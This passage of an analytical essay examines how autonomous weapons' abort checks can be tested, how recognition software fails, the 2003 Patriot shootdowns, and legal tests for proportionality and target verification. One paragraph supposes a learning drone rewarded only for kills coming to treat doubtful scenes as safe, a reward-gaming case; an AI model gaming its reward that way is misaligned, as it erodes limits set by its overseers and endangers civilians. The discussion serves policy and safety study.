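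Suppose testers want to show that a check misses fewer than 1 per cent of breaches. They stage situations in which the munition should abort and count how often it fails to. If the true miss rate is p, the check has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials in a row. For p = 1 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. So if the check passes all 299, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 1 per cent. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 ÷ p.

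Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 tests without a miss. The documentation for *reliability*, a software package for engineers, gives the same figure for showing that a product is 99.9 per cent reliable.

Each of these trials must be a case where a strike would breach the limit. If testers flew ordinary missions and such cases arose in 5 per cent of them, they would need twenty times as many flights.

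| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Staged breaches, all caught | Ordinary flights, if 5% involve a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 580 |
| 1% | 299 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 60,000 |

Staging the breaches is much cheaper, but the trials then cover only the kinds of breach that the testers thought of.

Military testers often accept less certainty. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre that advises on test planning, describes an invented drone that must average at least 100 flying hours between failures. Testers fly it for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once, which gives 80 per cent confidence. A drone that fell just short of the requirement would still pass about one time in five. That may be tolerable for mechanical breakdowns, which mostly lead to expense and delay. For missed aborts, accepting 80 per cent confidence would reduce the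 299 trials to 161, but a check that misses 1 per cent of breaches would have a one-in-five chance of being approved.

A low breach rate per run also adds up over a campaign. In the quiet area of the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 runs end in a breach, or 0.5 per cent. Over 200 independent runs, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the check missed only one breach in 1,000, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. This reduction is the reason to run 3,000 trials instead of the 10 or 20 that a programme short of money might run. A check that misses one breach in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row.

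### When a trial goes wrong, or resembles the last one

Safety monitors in self-driving cars resemble an abort check because they either allow the car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) worked out what a very sceptical assessor could conclude from such a monitor's record. Their assessor had reached 95 per cent confidence after a long run of successes and then saw one failure.

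The number of further successes an assessor needed to regain confidence depended on whether the records distinguished wrongly allowing a manoeuvre from wrongly intervening. In one case, an assessor who made the distinction needed about a thousand times as many as one who recorded only "failure". Under weaker starting assumptions, no number was enough. The less detailed records produced more confidence, when they should have produced less. A weapons programme that reports a single "error rate" for its abort check could mislead its own officials in the same way, so it should report missed and false aborts separately.

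The formula for the number of trials also assumes that they are independent. Three thousand flights over one range in one month's weather are closer to a single long trial, because they share whatever conditions made the first flight easy. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who doubted that successive results were independent. As the record without failures grew, this assessor's confidence first rose and then fell, because a long lucky spell in easy conditions became a plausible explanation for the record.

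Evidence from real use would help, but it is hard to judge whether each decision was correct. If a car's monitor brakes and no collision follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Staff on a test range know whether a bus contains dummies because they put them there, but when a munition aborts an attack on a bus in war, the bus drives away and nobody learns whether it had passengers. A loitering munition also destroys its recordings when it strikes, and without a radio link it cannot transmit them first.

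### Do trials resemble war?

The statistics apply only to conditions like those of the trials. In March 2026 the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". It wants to fill the gaps with simulation, provided testers keep comparing the simulations with physical tests. Cummings (2026) is more worried. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, she argues from the evidence of self-driving cars that hidden faults emerge only in real-world testing, and that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommended that test plans specify how much simulation they will use and how testers will validate it.

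An experiment by US Navy and Air Force laboratories shows how much accuracy can fall between simulated and real images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 neural networks to identify ten types of vehicle from simulated radar images. They added heavy noise during training to prepare the networks for real images. The networks then averaged 94 per cent accuracy on simulated images without noise and 79 per cent on real images of the same types. Without the added noise in training, accuracy on a set of real images was 11 to 26 per cent. The networks were identifying vehicles rather than looking for civilians, but an abort check that had passed 3,000 simulated trials could be similarly less accurate in reality.

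### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Much of the public research on recognising targets uses synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images of the ground at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years the main test for this research has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Modern neural networks correctly identify about 99 per cent of the images.

Shaya (2026) tested what that score means in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* A network trained on the complete images scored 99.1 per cent. Shaya then blacked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground left around the edge. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differed in some way that the network could learn.

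This shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya repeated the work on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. When training and test images came from the same settings, the network scored 90.8 per cent. When it was trained in two simple settings and tested in the three others, the score fell to 22.8 per cent. Blacking out the background raised the score to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A larger model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

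In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2021) describes a soldier whose data feed shows civilians in front of a building. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is true, but it would have been the same if the street had been empty. Devitt cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition that someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false. Shaya's network fails a similar test, because it can go on naming a vehicle after someone has removed it. An ordinary trial, with the civilians or vehicle present, would record a success in both cases. To detect the problem, testers have to change the fact that matters, for instance by emptying the bus and leaving everything else as it was, and see whether the decision changes.

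Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved away from those in the training data. With the amount of training data fixed, Shaya's network averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Shaya also tested a library in which 30 types had images from the test angle and ten did not. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten types to one of the other 30. If a munition's library contained launchers from every angle and a local model of bus from only one, the munition might classify the bus as a launcher when viewing it from another angle.

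Shaya's scores do not measure how often that would happen. Naming the exact model among 40 is harder than telling a bus from a launcher, and confusing two kinds of van would be harmless. The experiment also scored the network's answers without considering its confidence, so a confidence threshold might have stopped some of the errors. Shaya suggests that, because the angle is always known, the system can refer an image to an analyst if the library has nothing from a similar angle. A munition out of contact would abort instead. Checking the angle is about as easy as comparing the munition's position with a map.

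### Results from cameras

Cameras are the more likely way to notice passengers. Researchers from the Dutch institute TNO, the German institute Fraunhofer and several arms companies tested off-the-shelf software on unpublished military footage from France and Norway, so the software could not have trained on it. The footage contains 10,683 labelled people and vehicles, some small or partly hidden by trees. Their paper, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best program achieved an average precision of 29 per cent. Average precision combines how many objects a program finds with how many of its detections are false, and a perfect program would score 100.

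The programs did worst on small objects seen from the air. None scored above 10 per cent for these on a stricter version of the measure, which requires the software to outline each object accurately. This is the most worrying result for an abort check, because a person on the ground is a small object to a munition high above. On the same measure, all the programs without extra training scored at least 58 per cent for people who appeared large in the picture, which supports the idea of flying lower for a better look.

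Some of the low scores exaggerate the problem. The software sometimes found a tank but left the gun barrel out of its outline, which lowered the score but would not matter to a commander. Liezenga and colleagues also used programs that had never trained on military images, and they conclude that training on such images is still crucial. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved the results for views from the air but worsened them for views from the ground. The researchers say it is an open question what would count as reasonable performance in combat.

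*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), another TNO study, applied a general-purpose image model to 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model identified the kind of vehicle correctly in 81 per cent of pictures from one video, 88 per cent from another and only 45 per cent from the third. The researchers were not trying to build the best possible classifier, so the differences between the videos matter more than the accuracy itself. A munition flying in the conditions of the third video would misidentify most vehicles, even though the average across the three videos is respectable.

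### Noticing the unfamiliar

Since tests cannot cover everything, designers would like the software to abort when it recognises that an input is unlike anything in its training. Researchers usually measure how well software recognises such inputs by how often it rates a familiar item as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On five standard sets of ordinary images, the method in *SphOR* (2025) scored between 84.1 and 99.1 per cent.

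A model with a high rating can still make many mistakes at the setting a weapon would have to use. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested three image models on photographs of near-identical dwarf statues. The models had pictures of only half the statues. The best model had a rating of 92.6 per cent, but when set to accept 90 per cent of the known statues, it also accepted 21.6 per cent of the unknown ones. The worst model accepted 67.4 per cent. The best model's figure fell to about one in thirteen when the best match was compared with the runner-up instead of being used alone. A munition that had to accept nine in ten real launchers would face the same kind of trade-off, although statues are not vehicles and near-identical objects are an especially hard case.

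Rainey and colleagues tested the idea on images of military vehicles, using four of their networks and a method that flags images unlike the training data. On real radar images taken from the usual angles, the networks made fewer errors on images that passed as familiar than on flagged ones, but they still misidentified 8 to 24 per cent of the images that passed. The method also flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the simulated images without noise, although the networks identified more than 90 per cent of those images correctly. A munition that aborted at every flag would have called off a large share of its good attacks and still struck the wrong vehicle fairly often. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the flag is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

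### One fault, two failures

Their flag also shared a weakness with the classifier, because both relied on the same network's internal description of the image. If that description leaves out what distinguishes a bus from a launcher, neither can recover it.

Shared hardware can cause the same problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target in 2 per cent of runs, and that its civilian check misses people 10 per cent of the time. If the two errors were independent, they would occur together in 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 per cent of runs. But suppose one camera does both jobs, and half of the mistaken identifications come from glare that also hides the people. Then the errors occur together in about 1.1 per cent of runs, more than five times the rate testers would calculate by measuring each function separately and multiplying the results.

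Self-driving cars reduce this risk by separating the software that plans a manoeuvre from the software that checks it. A weapon could similarly use radar to find the target and a thermal camera to look for people. Running several copies of the software is less useful. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes groups of networks that engineers train from different starting points to get steadier estimates of confidence, but if they all use the same camera, mud on its lens will affect every network. Separate sensors add weight and cost, which matter for a small munition that destroys itself, and smoke or a low battery could still affect both sensors.

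Devitt suggests treating the loss of a source of confirmation as a reason to stop. In her example, a drone normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming leaves only the camera, its evidence may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. This rule would be sensible for a drone with a human operator, but it would rule out a munition that never has one.

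### What nobody has published

These experiments tested parts of the abort task, mostly recognising vehicles, and usually used software no army has fielded. None measured an onboard abort for excessive civilian harm. No public source gives a missed-abort rate for a weapon in service, the number of breach trials a weapon passed before approval, or the rate officials considered acceptable. Armed forces have reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew which buses a munition ignored could park beside them.

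The figures may not exist in secret either. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz urged the Pentagon to develop tools for measuring the errors of military AI. Kuntz found no sign of department-wide accuracy measures that commanders could use to predict the effects of such systems, though some programmes had excellent measures.

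### The comparison with human error

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that an abort check should be judged against human performance, as Arkin argued for his ethical governor. Officers and aircrews miss some breaches too, so a check that misses one in ten may be no worse than they are. People made the misidentifications to which the US manual attributes most collateral damage incidents, and a general approved the 2017 Mosul strike without knowing that civilians were in the building.

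Devitt adds that for most of the history of long-range weapons, a shot landed even if a child walked into the target building after launch. A missile that could detect the child and turn away would have better information than the person who fired it. For a missile already aimed at a known building, the alternative to an imperfect abort is no abort, so even a check that catches half of breaches would save lives, provided that commanders did not fire more freely because of it. The case is weaker for the loitering munition, because without it the commander might use a crewed aircraft, wait for a drone with a working link, or not attack.

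The evidence on human error shows that people make deadly mistakes, but not how often. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many attacks people called off correctly, how many they should have called off, and how many they called off unnecessarily. The Pentagon has not properly compared its forecasts with results even for strikes that went ahead, as Garlasco and Lewis complained. A fair experiment would show crews and software the same recorded scenes, whose true contents are known, and count both missed and unnecessary aborts.

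Even a munition that did better than crews in such a comparison could do more harm in use. Suppose crews miss 20 per cent of breaches and the munition misses 10 per cent. Crews make 1,000 attack runs in the quiet area, where 50 would breach the limit, and miss 10 of them. If commanders send the munition to the busy area because it scored better, and 300 runs there would breach the limit, it misses 30. The munition's errors would also be less varied. A hundred munitions with the same software would all overlook the same kind of bus until someone noticed and corrected the fault, whereas a hundred officers would differ in what they overlooked.

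People can disagree about which aborts a test should count as errors. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, about a young girl in Afghanistan who herded goats around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not shoot her, although Scharre thinks a machine might have treated her as a lawful target. The soldiers' decision would count as an error in a test that scored every lawful attack not carried out as a false abort.

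## What happens when the weapon or its surroundings behave unexpectedly?

A limit loaded into a weapon is an instruction to its software, so it constrains the weapon only while the weapon behaves as its designers foresaw. Suppose the loitering munition may search one fixed area, but its navigation system is wrong by two kilometres. The abort check works as written, but it compares the false position with the boundary and detects no breach, so the munition keeps searching over a village that the commander had excluded.

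Physical limits are more reliable because they hold whatever the weapon's software does. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, and one with fuel for an hour cannot search for three. Blanchard and colleagues note that an AI system's unpredictability is always bounded, because its hardware and software allow only a certain range of actions. A commander may therefore be able to limit the harm a weapon can do without being able to predict what it will do within that limit.

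### Four sources of surprise

A weapon's surroundings can change after activation. Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give the example of the newer version of the Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours. In that time, an enemy may drive a mobile radar from open country to a street beside a school. The risk of such changes grows with the length of the search. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, during a one-hour search and about 4 per cent during a five-minute search. The ICRC expects users to allow for every "reasonably foreseeable" change of this kind before activation, but this does not cover changes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

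Inputs can also differ from anything in the software's training data. Researchers looking for weaknesses have found image-recognition programs that labelled school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Designers have trouble anticipating such mistakes because no soldier would make them. They can list conditions that confuse people, such as fog or darkness, but the software fails under different conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that even a weapon with a better overall record than soldiers would sometimes fail where a soldier would not.

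Software and integration faults appear when parts that work separately fail together. In December 2024 the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook American fighter jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea for Houthi missiles and fired two missiles at them. One jet was destroyed after its crew ejected. People decided to fire, but the ship's system for telling friend from foe was not working, and the crew on watch did not know it. A Navy officer quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said the underlying software problem was "across the board", not confined to cruisers. Tens of Navy ships had the same weak point, which the Navy found after one of them had shot down a friendly aircraft.

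Finally, weapons can interact with each other or with an enemy's systems. Ten munitions might share what they detect so that they don't all attack the same vehicle. If one mistakes a bus for a launcher, the other nine may treat its report as confirmation. The ICRC warns that designers may be able to predict a complex swarm's behavior only as probabilities, and it doubts that a commander could direct such a swarm or limit its effects as the law requires. The problem is worse with an enemy's weapons because no one can test the two sides' software together before the war.

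### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they do not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many aircraft and radar tracks are far easier to misread.

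During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003 when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a missile coming straight at them on their screen and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

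The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. Engineers had based the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile on missiles from all over the world, although Iraq's known threat was much narrower. An aircraft descending to land could meet these criteria. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery lacked one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. The army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado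 as its flight path changed.

US Central Command published a briefer account of its investigation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. Together, these findings are more troubling than negligence would have been, because the procedures did not prevent the shot even when the crew followed them.

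After that shootdown, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier over central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and a second battery soon did the same. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the two reports made everyone more confident in the mistaken identification, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

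Hawley describes the end of the incident differently. In this account, radar interference had created a track of a missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order released the missiles. One searched with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18. Central Command's public summary did not explain why the operators were deceived. If Hawley is right, the standby setting was a sensible precaution that failed because the command to prepare the launchers also, in effect, fired them.

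Operators could also have aborted the missile in flight, and Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who did not. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles in a war with some 41,000 allied flights, or more than 4,000 flights for every missile. Batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The panel found that the largely automatic operating method suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, and it recommended more operator control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the Patriots engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage.

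A 2003 Army briefing went further and urged crews to operate the system manually. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the briefing: "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." "Autonomous" may refer here to a battery cut off from its headquarters, as it does in the British inquiry. The loitering munition would also be autonomous in that sense.

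These cases show what can happen when people use a target profile in conditions it was not written for. They do not test control through limits set in advance, because people were at the controls. Without the crew, the profile would have been just as broad, and there would have been nobody who might have waited before firing.

### The Golden Horde test

On 15 December 2020, in a test for the Golden Horde programme, a US Air Force F-16 dropped two experimental bombs that could communicate with each other and choose between targets. Before the flight, planners had loaded the bombs with rules of engagement and a list of permitted group behaviours, or "plays". The bombs detected a satellite navigation jammer, determined from their rules that it was not the most important target, and jointly selected two others, but hit neither.

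According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, an "improper weapon software load" prevented the software that chose the targets from passing its commands to the navigation system. Without new coordinates, the bombs flew to a preset "fail-safe target location". Air Force Magazine (2021) reported the same sequence, but relied on the laboratory's statement. On 19 February 2021 the laboratory flew a second test with four bombs, which struck several targets. Janes reported that this showed the software problem had been solved.

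The fallback worked because it did not depend on detecting the fault. The navigation system already held a safe destination and kept it until another replaced it. In the Patriot case, by contrast, the computer treated the lack of a reply from the Tornado's transponder as one sign of a hostile missile, so a broken transponder made an attack more likely.

This success was modest, because a preset destination protects against a missing command but not a wrong one. If the faulty software had sent the coordinates of a farmhouse, the bombs would presumably have flown there. The test also took place under controlled conditions, where planners could choose an empty fallback point in advance. In a war, they would have to assume that the point would stay empty until the bombs arrived, just as the commander assumes that the target area will not change.

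### When an enemy knows the abort rule

An enemy can exploit a fixed abort rule. If a munition aborts whenever it detects a red cross, an enemy might put the symbol on military equipment. If it aborts near civilians, an enemy might keep its launchers among them. Additional Protocol I forbids improper use of the red cross and the use of civilians as shields. Under the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so the attacker still cannot ignore the people around the launcher.

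Human commanders face the same tactics but can respond to them. An officer who has seen the same "ambulance" beside a missile battery three nights in a row can ask for more intelligence or consult a lawyer. A munition out of contact will still abort on the fourth night. If commanders lose enough attacks this way, they may remove the ambulance symbol from the list of abort triggers, which would endanger the crews and patients of real ambulances.

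Keeping the rules secret would make them harder to exploit, but relief organisations could not then check that a weapon would recognise their vehicles. Outside experts could not find errors that the weapon's developers had missed, and other governments would have to trust that the limits existed at all. Secrecy also may not last, because an enemy can watch which attacks the weapon breaks off. For example, radar crews can learn that switching off the radar may save them from a Harpy without seeing its software.

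A government could publish part of the abort rule. Announcing that a weapon aborts when it detects protected symbols gives away little, since the law already protects them. Publishing exact thresholds and the weaknesses of particular sensors would help an enemy much more, and hospitals would have much less use for those details. Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine them, although the public would then have to rely on the reviewers. A casualty ceiling is the hardest case, because publishing it would let outsiders judge whether it was too high but would also let an enemy estimate roughly how many civilians to keep nearby to make the weapon abort.

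### What an abort leads to

A munition that aborts its attack still has to go somewhere. A loitering munition can climb away and resume its search if it aborts early enough. A glide bomb has no engine, so it can only steer to a different impact point, and it can reach fewer of these as it loses height. An abort two seconds before impact might move the explosion from the target vehicle to the houses behind it. Designers therefore need to compare the harm of striking with the harm of diverting at each point in the flight, because an abort rule based only on the original target could increase the harm.

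Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the second missile the Gettysburg fired in 2024 passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target and exploded in the sea. The same miss over a city could have killed people. No one aborted the missile. According to the Navy's investigation, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

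Self-destruction can stop a weapon that would otherwise keep searching, but it has to happen in a suitable place. Destroying a munition in the air still scatters debris, and if the mechanism fails, the warhead may lie unexploded where a farmer or a child can find it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions demands both self-destruction and self-deactivation, which makes sense if neither works every time. A single crash could also disable both the search and the self-destruct timer if the same computer runs them.

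Aborting can also endanger the people the weapon is defending. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission in time, so one could have killed people in a crowded camp before a unit was allowed to fire. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

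No single fallback suits every weapon. A munition hunting vehicles behind enemy lines can usually hold fire and leave things roughly as they were, unless the vehicle is about to fire on someone. But a missile defence battery that holds fire lets the incoming missile through. A designer has to know the mission before deciding what the weapon should do when something goes wrong, and a weapon that performs several missions may need several fallbacks.

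### Weapons that learn after activation

Engineers train most machine-learning software before use, then freeze it and test the frozen version. Some systems keep learning while they operate. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) describes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results. This lets the system adapt to surroundings that its designers did not foresee, but also makes its behaviour hard to predict or explain.

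Such learning would undermine the evidence from testing, since the weapon in use would no longer be the version that passed the trials. It could also weaken the limits. Suppose a reusable armed drone scores a point for each launcher it destroys and nothing for an abort. Over many flights it may learn that aborting earns no points and come to rate doubtful scenes as safe. Blanchard and colleagues list badly specified rewards of this kind among the hazards of autonomous weapons. A loitering munition has less chance to learn from its own strikes, because the first one destroys it, but networked munitions could pass what they learn to others.

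The ICRC concludes that a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any use, if learning during an attack can lead it to apply force in ways its user did not foresee. Hua disagrees that unpredictability alone should decide the matter. Such systems can process large amounts of data quickly and might one day protect civilians better than people do, in which case requiring a person to approve every attack could lead to more deaths. Hua starts from the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test, under which it must be reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law, though the user need not foresee each action. Hua would add that designers should program the weapon to make compliance as likely as they can, beyond what is merely reasonable.

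People can sometimes predict that a system will follow rules without knowing exactly what it will do. A chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move but can safely predict that it will be legal, because the rules are part of the program and a computer can check every move against them perfectly. No such check exists for whether a bus is full. Predicting that a learning weapon will follow its rules would require evidence about versions of it that do not exist yet, and the weapon would learn partly by making mistakes with live warheads.

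A more cautious design would let a weapon adapt how it flies, for instance in strong wind or with a damaged wing, while keeping its target profile, limits and abort thresholds fixed. This fits the Geneva draft's rule against weapons that significantly modify their own mission parameters. Changes in flight can still affect target recognition, because a new flight path changes the angles from which the camera sees its targets.

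### Close human control as the default

Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that a commander can answer for what a weapon does only if the real battlefield resembles the one the commander had in mind when activating it. Confidence in that resemblance falls as the surroundings become more crowded and changeable, and as the search gets longer. If the weapon then does something terrible, the commander, programmers and testers can all plausibly plead that nobody could have foreseen it.

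They therefore propose a precautionary default in which a person chooses each target, or chooses from targets that a program suggests, unless states have agreed on an exception for a particular weapon and use. Each exception would set conditions on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, a system that only shoots down incoming projectiles, in well-ordered surroundings, could select its own targets while a person supervised it with the power to stop it. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would be a reason for closer control.

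The ICRC's proposals also treat different weapons differently, but they permit any weapon that meets the restrictions and is not banned. The precautionary default keeps any weapon that states have not discussed under close control. This matters most for weapons not yet invented, about which there is no evidence. But if exceptions needed consensus, a single state could block an exception for a useful and fairly safe weapon. The default would also require a treaty that the major military powers have so far declined to negotiate.

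The Patriot shootdowns are awkward for this proposal because people were supervising the system, and missile defence is the kind of use for which Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider an exception. They acknowledge that people tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only role is to overrule the machine's decision, and they call for better training and for software that explains its choices. Hawley is more pessimistic and thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If Hawley is right, the case for close human control rests on people choosing targets with enough time and information, because a person with one minute and a misleading symbol on a screen adds little.

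Defenders of limits set in advance can also accept that surprises will happen and argue that a small area and a short search keep them tolerable. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who reject "boxed autonomy" in general, partly concede this. They would accept it where the space and time are so restricted that people can reliably trace the choice of target to the human who launched the attack. A salvo fired at one line of tanks that an operator has already identified would qualify. They would not make an exception for a Brimstone missile searching a larger box for any armour, though they call that a borderline case.

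How well the reply works depends on the kind of surprise:

| Source of surprise | What a small area and short search achieve | What they do not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings | Less time for civilians to arrive or the military situation to change | A bus that arrives in the last minute |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Planners can survey the area and remove some unknowns | An object already in the area that the software misreads |
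| Software or integration faults | A faulty weapon can do less before its time runs out | A fault in the clock or navigation that enforces the limit, or one shared by every munition |
| Interaction | Fewer weapons meet each other | Errors that spread in seconds, or an enemy who moves civilians into the area |

A short time limit would not have protected the Tornado, because the whole engagement took about a minute. A limit on area would have helped only if it had kept the Patriot's missiles away from the routes allied aircraft used to return home. The British inquiry found that planners had not considered the missiles' reach when they set those routes.

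Whether a small area is safe depends mostly on what is in it. A munition can misidentify every object it detects over an empty stretch of sea without harming a civilian, but a single error beside a busy road, even in the first minute, can kill everyone on a bus.

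## Can civilian harm be judged lawful before the target is known?

The proportionality rule requires a commander to compare the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage anticipated. Both depend on what the weapon hits, where and when, and nobody knows any of this when the loitering munition takes off. It may strike a vehicle in an empty field after ten minutes or one beside a bus after forty. The military advantage also depends on whether the vehicle is protecting a river crossing or waiting for spare parts.

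The ICRC holds that the commander can still judge the attack at launch, by judging every strike that might follow. On this view, an onboard abort is a backup to a legal judgement that a person has already made. Aurel Sari holds that part of the judgement has to wait until the weapon has found its target, so an onboard abort may be part of that judgement.

### The ICRC's test: every possible strike

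The ICRC starts from the premise that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon can operate without people after activation, so they have to make this determination beforehand. The determination must cover every strike the weapon might make anywhere in the area while active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

The ICRC's test is much stricter than judging the average strike. Suppose an air-defence vehicle is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. A strike would kill no civilians in 19 of them and ten in the last, which is beside a market. The expected toll before launch is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 deaths, well below the limit of two. The commander still could not launch under this test unless ten deaths would be acceptable for destroying this vehicle. The commander would first have to exclude the market from the search area or wait until it closed.

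The commander also has to consider the least valuable target the munition might find. If one radar in the area guards a crossing and another belongs to a battery whose launchers are wrecked, a strike on the second must be lawful too. The commander must also consider indirect harm. If a strike could cut the power to a hospital, the ICRC would include any reasonably foreseeable deaths that resulted, however late or far away they occurred. Few commanders could work through all this for a large area, which is why the ICRC's proposed treaty has tight restrictions.

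The basic logic is sound. A commander who has surveyed a stretch of desert and found only three vehicles, all enemy air defences, does not need to know which one the munition will hit. But the word "possible" is a problem, because a shepherd might cross the desert, and no launch would pass if every conceivable strike counted. The ICRC softens the test by asking about reasonably foreseeable changes, but it does not say how unlikely a change must be before a commander may ignore it. The test is also not in the treaty. The ICRC derives it from the premise that machines cannot make legal determinations, which Sari rejects.

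### Sari's answer: verification continues after launch

Sari begins with the duty to verify the target because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so someone must first establish that the target is one. Article 57 refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people or objects, not classes of them. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the object on camera is a launcher or a lorry.

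Court rulings support this reading. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, argued on appeal that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected this and looked at who had been targeted in each incident.

Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
2. assessing how reliable the information is;
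3. legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target counts as a military objective;
4. individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other steps were about.

Sari then works out who does what for two weapons, one modelled on the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, and one modelled on the SPICE-250, which matches camera images. For the second, Sari imagines a more autonomous mission than usual, in which the bomb searches an area for several types of target and chooses among those it finds.

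| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 on the imagined mission |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects transmissions | People supply the target profiles; the weapon searches and detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon checks the match | People set the required confidence; the weapon classifies each object |
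| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on one transmitter | The weapon ranks the objects, picks one and tracks it until impact |

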